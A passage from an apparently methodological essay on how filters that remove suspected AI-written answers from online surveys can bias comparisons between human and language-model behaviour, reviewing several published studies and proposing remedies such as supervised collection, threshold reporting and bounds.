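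Their solution is to plant wrong suggestions in a small share of tasks and pay a bonus for correcting them. This works when the researcher supplies the assistant. A researcher can't plant errors in a worker's own chatbot, so they would have to add questions that chatbots are known to get wrong. Yin and colleagues caution that adding such questions may make the set of tasks less representative.

### Screening with cognitive biases

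A researcher can add questions that people and models tend to answer differently, instead of looking for copying in the study's own labels. *Just Be Human* uses 11 such questions from research on cognitive biases, the systematic ways human judgment departs from logic or probability. In one, people read that a random draw produced the number 65, then estimate what percentage of United Nations members are African countries. In another, they read about five spins of a two-color roulette wheel and predict the next result.

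A standard machine-learning classifier learned to separate the answers of 914 Prolific participants from 2,574 sets of AI answers. The AI answers came from 12 models and a survey-taking system that Sean Westwood designed to imitate people. In each test, the classifier trained on all but one of the 13 sources and then had to recognize answers from the one left out, which is stricter than testing it on new answers from a model it had trained on.

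The average AUC was 0.993, and it was 0.983 for Westwood's system. At the cut-off that caught 95% of the AI answers, the false positive rate averaged 1.3%. It rose as high as 3.2% when the classifier was trained only on older models from companies other than the tested model's. Using only the three most informative questions gave the same average AUC, with a false positive rate of 1.9%.

These results are impressive for so few questions. At a 1.3% false positive rate, about 89% of the flagged respondents would be AI if AI made up 10% of the sample, but only 42% if it made up 1%. Researchers also wouldn't know which cut-off catches 95% of a new model's answers.

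The test identifies who answered the screening questions, but a person can answer those honestly and then use a chatbot for the tedious part of the study. Most of the models also answered each question separately, whereas a chatbot that takes a whole survey receives the questions together.

*Just Be Human* argues that hidden AI use makes its results conservative. This is mostly right for the false positive rate. A rate of 1.3% amounts to about 12 of the 914 participants. If nine of those 12 had let a chatbot answer, only three flags would be mistakes.

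The argument is weaker for the detection rate. Hidden AI answers are labeled "human" in the training data, so the classifier may learn to accept similar ones. If the hidden answers came from agents that behave unlike the 13 tested sources, the reported accuracy would barely fall, but the classifier could miss such agents in real surveys.

It also doesn't cover people who weren't in the sample. The study admitted only native English speakers with a good record on Prolific, and half of the 86 people it excluded had taken more than 15 minutes. The classifier might flag the people left out more or less often than those who remained.

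### People without the usual biases

Several of the 11 questions have a correct answer. One asks how many two-person committees a group of ten can form, which is 45. Another asks whether a large or a small hospital records more days on which over 60% of newborns are boys. The small one does, because percentages vary more in small samples, but many people say "about the same". Someone who has studied statistics may get both right, and a capable model presumably does too.

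The classifier doesn't mark answers as right or wrong, and *Just Be Human* stresses that respondents need only answer in a characteristically human way, so one correct answer won't necessarily get someone flagged. But someone who avoids the usual errors on several questions has fewer chances to give a characteristically human answer, especially on the three-question version. These puzzles are also famous, so psychology students may recognize them and remember the answers.

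*Just Be Human* doesn't say which participants the classifier wrongly flagged. If 5% of people have enough statistical training to avoid most of the biases, the classifier could have wrongly flagged up to 26% of them and still had an overall false positive rate of 1.3%. Losing those people would rarely matter in a study of mood or shopping habits, but in a study that compares human and model reasoning, the screen could remove some of the best human reasoners and make people seem more prone to bias than they are. A researcher could measure this risk by giving the questions to statistically trained people under supervision and counting how many the classifier flags.

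## Published comparisons of people and models: what their exclusion rules did

Readers of a published comparison can often find out what its exclusion rule was, how many people the rule removed, and whether the outcome was related to sounding like a model, though they usually can't rerun the filter.

### Risk preferences

*Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) compared the risk attitudes of 54 models with those of 547 Prolific participants. Everyone answered a survey about activities such as skydiving and chose between small gambles and sure payments. In one experiment, participants also described two risky decisions from their own lives and rated chatbots' advice about them. In the other, they wrote advice about someone else's decisions.

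The preregistered rule excluded anyone who submitted a text that was mostly pasted, or that Pangram classified as at least 95% AI-generated. A text counted as mostly pasted if at least 80% of its characters came from pasting and the participant had made too few keystrokes or other inputs to have typed it. The published wording covers only the dilemmas, but the rule presumably applied to the written advice too.

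Each experiment recruited 420 people. After exclusions, 254 (60%) remained in one and 293 (70%) in the other. People were excluded for suspected AI use, but also for failed attention checks, failed comprehension quizzes, technical failures and off-topic answers. The paper's text gives no separate count for suspected AI use, so we know only that the AI rule removed at most 166 people from one experiment and 127 from the other.

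Pangram checked only what people wrote, but most of the outcomes were ratings and choices. On the small gambles, many models chose the option with the higher expected value, and the detector couldn't flag a person for choosing the same way. The filter would bias these outcomes only if people who write like a chatbot also have unusual attitudes to risk. Bias is more likely in the written advice, because someone who recommends keeping a job while trying out a new career may sound like a chatbot in both style and content.

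On the survey's seven-point scale, where higher scores mean more willingness to take risks, people averaged 3.03 and models 2.67, a gap of half a human standard deviation. By the worst-case formula, false flags could have created the whole gap only if Pangram had wrongly removed roughly the most cautious 20% of real participants. That rate is far above Pangram's measured false positive rates on unedited human writing, so the detector almost certainly didn't create this gap.

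The paper's main result for people is less secure. Survey scores predicted which advice participants preferred, with a slope of 0.168 and a standard error of 0.085, which is barely statistically significant. Adding or removing a few people could move the result to either side of the significance threshold. Fish and colleagues report no results without the exclusions, so readers can't tell whether the AI rule affected this one.

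The study also filtered the models, keeping only the 29 that passed tests of economic reasoning and gave consistent answers. It therefore compares attentive people with competent, consistent models, which is reasonable for its question but narrower than comparing people with models in general.

### Comparing groups of people

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's (2026) *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them to support a policy. A random third saw no disclosure, another third saw a label saying the chatbot was an AI, and the rest also learned that it had instructions to change their opinion. The label alone made practically no difference. Disclosing the instructions as well cut the average shift in opinion roughly in half, from about 13 points on a 100-point scale to 6.3.

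Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran each participant's writing through Pangram 4 as an additional check that they had not preregistered. It flagged 92 people, or 6.1%. Excluding them raised the estimated effect of disclosing the intent, compared with no disclosure, from 6.77 to 7.19 points. Across all five versions of the analysis, some of which also dropped conversations with technical errors, the estimate ranged from 6.43 to 7.19 points.

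False flags bias this kind of study less because they affect every group. If Pangram wrongly removes people who write polished prose, and those people are harder to persuade, the average shift in opinion among those who remain will be too high. But it will be too high by about the same amount in all three groups, so most of the error cancels when the researchers subtract one group's average from another's. In a comparison between people and a model, the error does not cancel this way, because the filter removes only people.

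The protection is incomplete if the treatment affects who gets flagged, as Aronow and colleagues showed for manipulation checks. Most of the flagged text came from the chat, after participants had seen the disclosure. People who learned of the chatbot's intent also sent slightly more messages, and Pangram flagged 18.7% of participants with more than 200 words of text but 0.7% of those with fewer than 50. The filter may therefore have removed more people, or a different kind of person, from the group that learned of the intent. The published check gives the 92 only as a total, so it doesn't show whether this happened, but the small change in the result suggests any such bias was minor.

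The two estimates also imply that the disclosure had almost no effect on the flagged people (about 0.3 points), assuming they were evenly spread across the groups. We would expect this if they pasted a chatbot's replies without reading much. But with only about 30 flagged people per group, the figure could easily be off by ten points.

### Agreement on labels

When crowd workers label texts, the outcome a study measures can be almost the same as how closely the workers resemble a model. Nakamura and colleagues recruited 165 crowd workers through the platform CloudResearch Connect, and these workers agreed with PhD students less often than most of the models did.

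The researchers disabled copying and pasting, and added a CAPTCHA and a form field that only bots would see. Their preregistered rules required participants to be native English speakers with a good record on the platform, to pass every attention and bot check, and to finish within 48 minutes. "Numerous" people failed the attention checks, and one took more than eight hours. None of the rules they describe removed anyone for giving the same labels as a model.

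Excluding workers who agreed too often with the models would have made the result circular. In a comparison that also included subject specialists, the models matched the students on 96% of labels for the texts the models disagreed about least, while crowd workers matched the students on only 66%. A crowd worker who read those texts as carefully as the students did would have matched the models almost every time. The rule would have removed these careful workers and made the crowd look even worse.

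Some AI-generated labels may remain in the crowd's data. Prolific warns that AI passes around 99.8% of traditional attention checks and that people can solve a CAPTCHA themselves before turning to a chatbot. A worker could also have photographed the screen for a chatbot. But hidden chatbot use would probably have brought the crowd's labels closer to the models', and therefore to the students', so it doesn't easily explain why the crowd did worse.

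### Creativity and diversity

A resemblance filter is most likely to distort a study of how varied or original people's writing is. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared short stories passed through a chain of six people with stories passed through six runs of GPT-4 Turbo. Other chains mixed people and AI. Independent raters found the all-AI stories more creative, averaging 5.10 against 4.35 on a seven-point scale. The all-human stories were far more diverse, scoring 0.53 against 0.19, where 0 means stories from the same prompt have identical embeddings.

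Li and colleagues dropped 40 of the 467 stories they collected, or 8.6%. They removed contributions if the participant admitted using AI or if the text had appeared without any typing. They also removed stories about a dragon and a world without pain, which several participants in different chains had submitted although the prompts didn't call for them. When they rejected a contribution, they also removed any later versions built on it, so one mistaken rejection early in a chain could eliminate several stories.

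Removing the stories that shared an irrelevant dragon plot was sensible, because strangers are very unlikely to invent the same one, so the stories probably came from a chatbot or some other shared source. But removing stories because they resemble each other directly increases measured diversity, whoever wrote them. The researchers must also have made this rule after reading the stories, since they couldn't have predicted that plot.

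By a rough calculation, the rule can't plausibly explain the main gap between human and AI diversity. The design had six chains for each prompt, which makes 15 pairs of stories. If two of the six stories were identical and every other pair differed by the human average, diversity would fall from 0.53 to 0.49. With three identical stories it would fall to 0.42, and five would have to be identical to bring it down to the AI's level. The rule could matter for smaller differences, such as the 0.11 drop that Li and colleagues found as human stories went through revisions.

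AI-written text tends to be less varied, so removing it is still justified in principle. In Xu and Malkin's survey about drones, answers from people flagged mainly for pasting had an average similarity to each other of 0.535, compared with 0.347 for the other answers. The flagged answers were also longer, with a median of 31 words compared with 12, and mentioned more themes.

A few AI-written answers hardly change the average similarity, though. If AI wrote 10% of the answers, only about 1% of pairs would consist of two AI answers. If AI and human answers are no more alike than two human answers, the average would rise from 0.347 to just 0.349, or to 0.364 if AI wrote 30%. The effect would be larger if AI answers also resembled many of the human ones, which is plausible when an AI answer covers several common themes at once.

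Other exclusion rules can favor AI text. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026), which tested whether writing with AI makes people's ideas more alike, kept 247 of 419 participants after requiring them to pass an attention check and write at least 40 words in each of two essays. It attributes much of the loss to automated respondents. These preregistered rules don't directly penalize sounding like a model, but a minimum length can move a human baseline towards the model because it might exclude terse people and is easy for a chatbot to meet.

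*Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) looks for good human ideas in areas that AI answers rarely cover, and finds that these areas persisted across 66 models. Suppose 20% of the human ideas fall in those areas, and a filter wrongly removes 10% of all the human ideas, every one of them an idea that models often produce too. The share in those areas would rise to 22%, even though people's ideas had not become more original.

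The table compares the four studies with the most detailed exclusion rules.

| Study | Reason for removal | Number removed | Is the outcome related to being model-like? | Results with and without the exclusions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish and colleagues | Pasting or a high Pangram score | At most 166 of 420 and 127 of 420 people | Weakly for ratings and choices, more for written advice | No |
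| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Pangram flag, in an extra check | 92 of 1,500 people | Little, since the study compares groups of people | Yes |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Attention, bot and time checks | Nobody for resembling a model | Strongly | Does not apply |
| Li and colleagues | Admitted AI use, untyped text or a repeated story | 40 of 467 stories | Very strongly for diversity | Main comparison uses only the cleaned stories |

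Only one study in the table shows the effect of its detector, and it is the study where the detector was least likely to matter. No published comparison of human and AI creativity, diversity or style seems to report the gap both with and without a filter that removes answers for resembling AI writing.

### Fixing the rule in advance

Prolific's *What to do with flagged responses?* advises researchers to write down their exclusion rule before collecting data. Otherwise they might, even unintentionally, choose the rule that gives the most interesting result. Writing the rule down takes almost no effort, but it won't cover surprises like the dragon stories.

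Nakamura and colleagues did better with a case their preregistered rules didn't cover. Three of their workers gave the same answer to all 20 questions. The researchers kept these workers in the main analysis and removed them only in a separate check.

An exclusion rule can be circular even if it is fixed in advance. Prolific's example rule would exclude responses with "generic phrasing" or a "suspiciously uniform tone" from the main analysis. A researcher who preregistered this rule for a study of human and AI writing styles would have to remove the people whose style was most like the AI's. The example also includes a second analysis with those responses restored, which would show how much the rule had changed the result.

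### Results at several thresholds

Reporting results without the filter and at several thresholds takes little extra work once the detector has run. Fish and colleagues could have repeated their analysis with no AI filter and with Pangram cut-offs of 50% and 95%. If the gap between people and models grew steadily as the filter became stricter, readers would know that the filter was contributing to the gap, but not whether it was removing answers written by people or by models.

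Reporting several results gives researchers more to choose from and readers more to interpret. Naming one version as the main result in advance largely solves this. Prolific asks researchers to report how many responses they flagged, by what criteria, and how many they excluded. When a study has several rules, a count for each one is much more useful than a total. The order in which the rules were applied also matters, because a person who fails two rules is counted only under the one applied first.

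Published baselines often lack even basic details. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports for 101 benchmarks that test AI on images and found human baselines in only 49. Only one of those 49 stated a time limit for the people taking the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, calls for the number of participants, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them and what resources they could use. If reports also gave the number of exclusions for each reason, readers could judge whether the final sample still represents the people recruited.

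### Testing the filter on known human answers

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite Pangram 4's reported false positive rate of 0.0041%. At that rate, the detector would be unlikely to flag even one honest participant out of 1,500. But the rate may not hold for short chat messages written while arguing with a bot. If the true rate for their participants was 1%, about 14 of the 92 flagged people were honest.

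Older human text could sometimes provide an easy test. Li and colleagues took their prompts from WritingPrompts, a 2018 dataset that also contains stories people wrote in response to such prompts. Those stories could show how often unconnected people come up with similar plots. The comparison would be imperfect because the stories come from Reddit hobbyists who were not working in a chain.

Otherwise, researchers need to collect some answers under supervision. If a detector flags none of 300 supervised answers, its false positive rate is probably below 1%, which would shift the human average by at most about 0.10 standard deviations. To lower that limit to 0.05, they would need about 1,200 supervised answers with no false flags. Researchers therefore need many more supervised answers to test a filter when they are looking for a small gap than when they are looking for a large one.

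### Upper and lower bounds

Researchers can also report a range that covers every possibility for the flagged answers. Nakamura and colleagues do something similar for texts whose correct label is unclear, calculating the average once with all of them labeled "no" and once with all of them labeled "yes".

In the invented survey from the theory section, the filter flagged 162 M answers and about five others. If all the flagged M answers came from a model and the other five from people, 35.6% of people chose M. If the flagged M answers all came from people and the other five from a model, 46.2% did. The true figure, 40%, is within this range, and the gap between people and the model is between 53.8 and 64.4 percentage points.

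The calculation treats every unflagged answer as human, so it can fail when the filter misses a lot of AI text. It can also produce a range too wide to answer the question. In that case, choosing one version of the filter would only hide that the data don't support a precise answer.

### The cost to workers

Rejecting an answer, unlike just excluding it from the analysis, affects the person who wrote it. According to Prolific, rejected participants aren't paid, the rejection stays on their record, and people with too many rejections can no longer take part in studies. Prolific therefore tells researchers not to reject anyone on suspicion alone, and calls false positives "a real harm".

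It does allow rejection, after a brief manual review, when its own authenticity checks give a submission the lowest rating. The checks for LLM use ignore writing style and have a reported false positive rate of 0.6%, but the chance of at least one false flag grows with the number of studies a person takes. The ChatGPT users in Sehgal and colleagues' sample had made almost 1,750 submissions each on average. If a tenth of those had gone through such a check, an honest worker with that history would expect about one false flag.

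The errors are also unlikely to be evenly spread. Someone who always drafts answers in another program could be flagged repeatedly, and a manual review of the text might not clear them if they also write like a chatbot. Prolific suggests messaging participants when an explanation might help. This takes time, and a dishonest person can invent an explanation, but paying a few people who cheated usually adds little to the cost of a study. Researchers can pay everyone whose case is doubtful and still exclude the answers from their analysis.

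### Supervised collection

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by watching people answer, in person or through a recording of the screen and room. They then have much less need to exclude answers for resembling a model's, so people who naturally answer that way can stay in the baseline, and honest workers don't have to defend their writing style.

A supervised sample can also give a more trustworthy average than a much larger online one. With 200 randomly chosen people, the standard error is about 0.07 standard deviations. A filter that wrongly removes 5% of people could shift an online sample's average by 0.23 standard deviations, however large the sample is.

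Besides its cost, supervision can introduce biases of its own. People who live near a university or agree to be recorded may differ from everyone else, and some will be less candid or take fewer risks when someone is watching. These effects could be worse than a little contamination in a study of private attitudes, but they matter less in tests of reasoning or labeling.

As a compromise, a researcher can collect most answers online and a smaller set under supervision, with the same questions and instructions. If the unfiltered online answers match the supervised ones, the researcher can leave them unfiltered. If only the filtered answers match, the researcher has good reason to use the filter. If neither matches, the researcher can at least report the supervised result separately.
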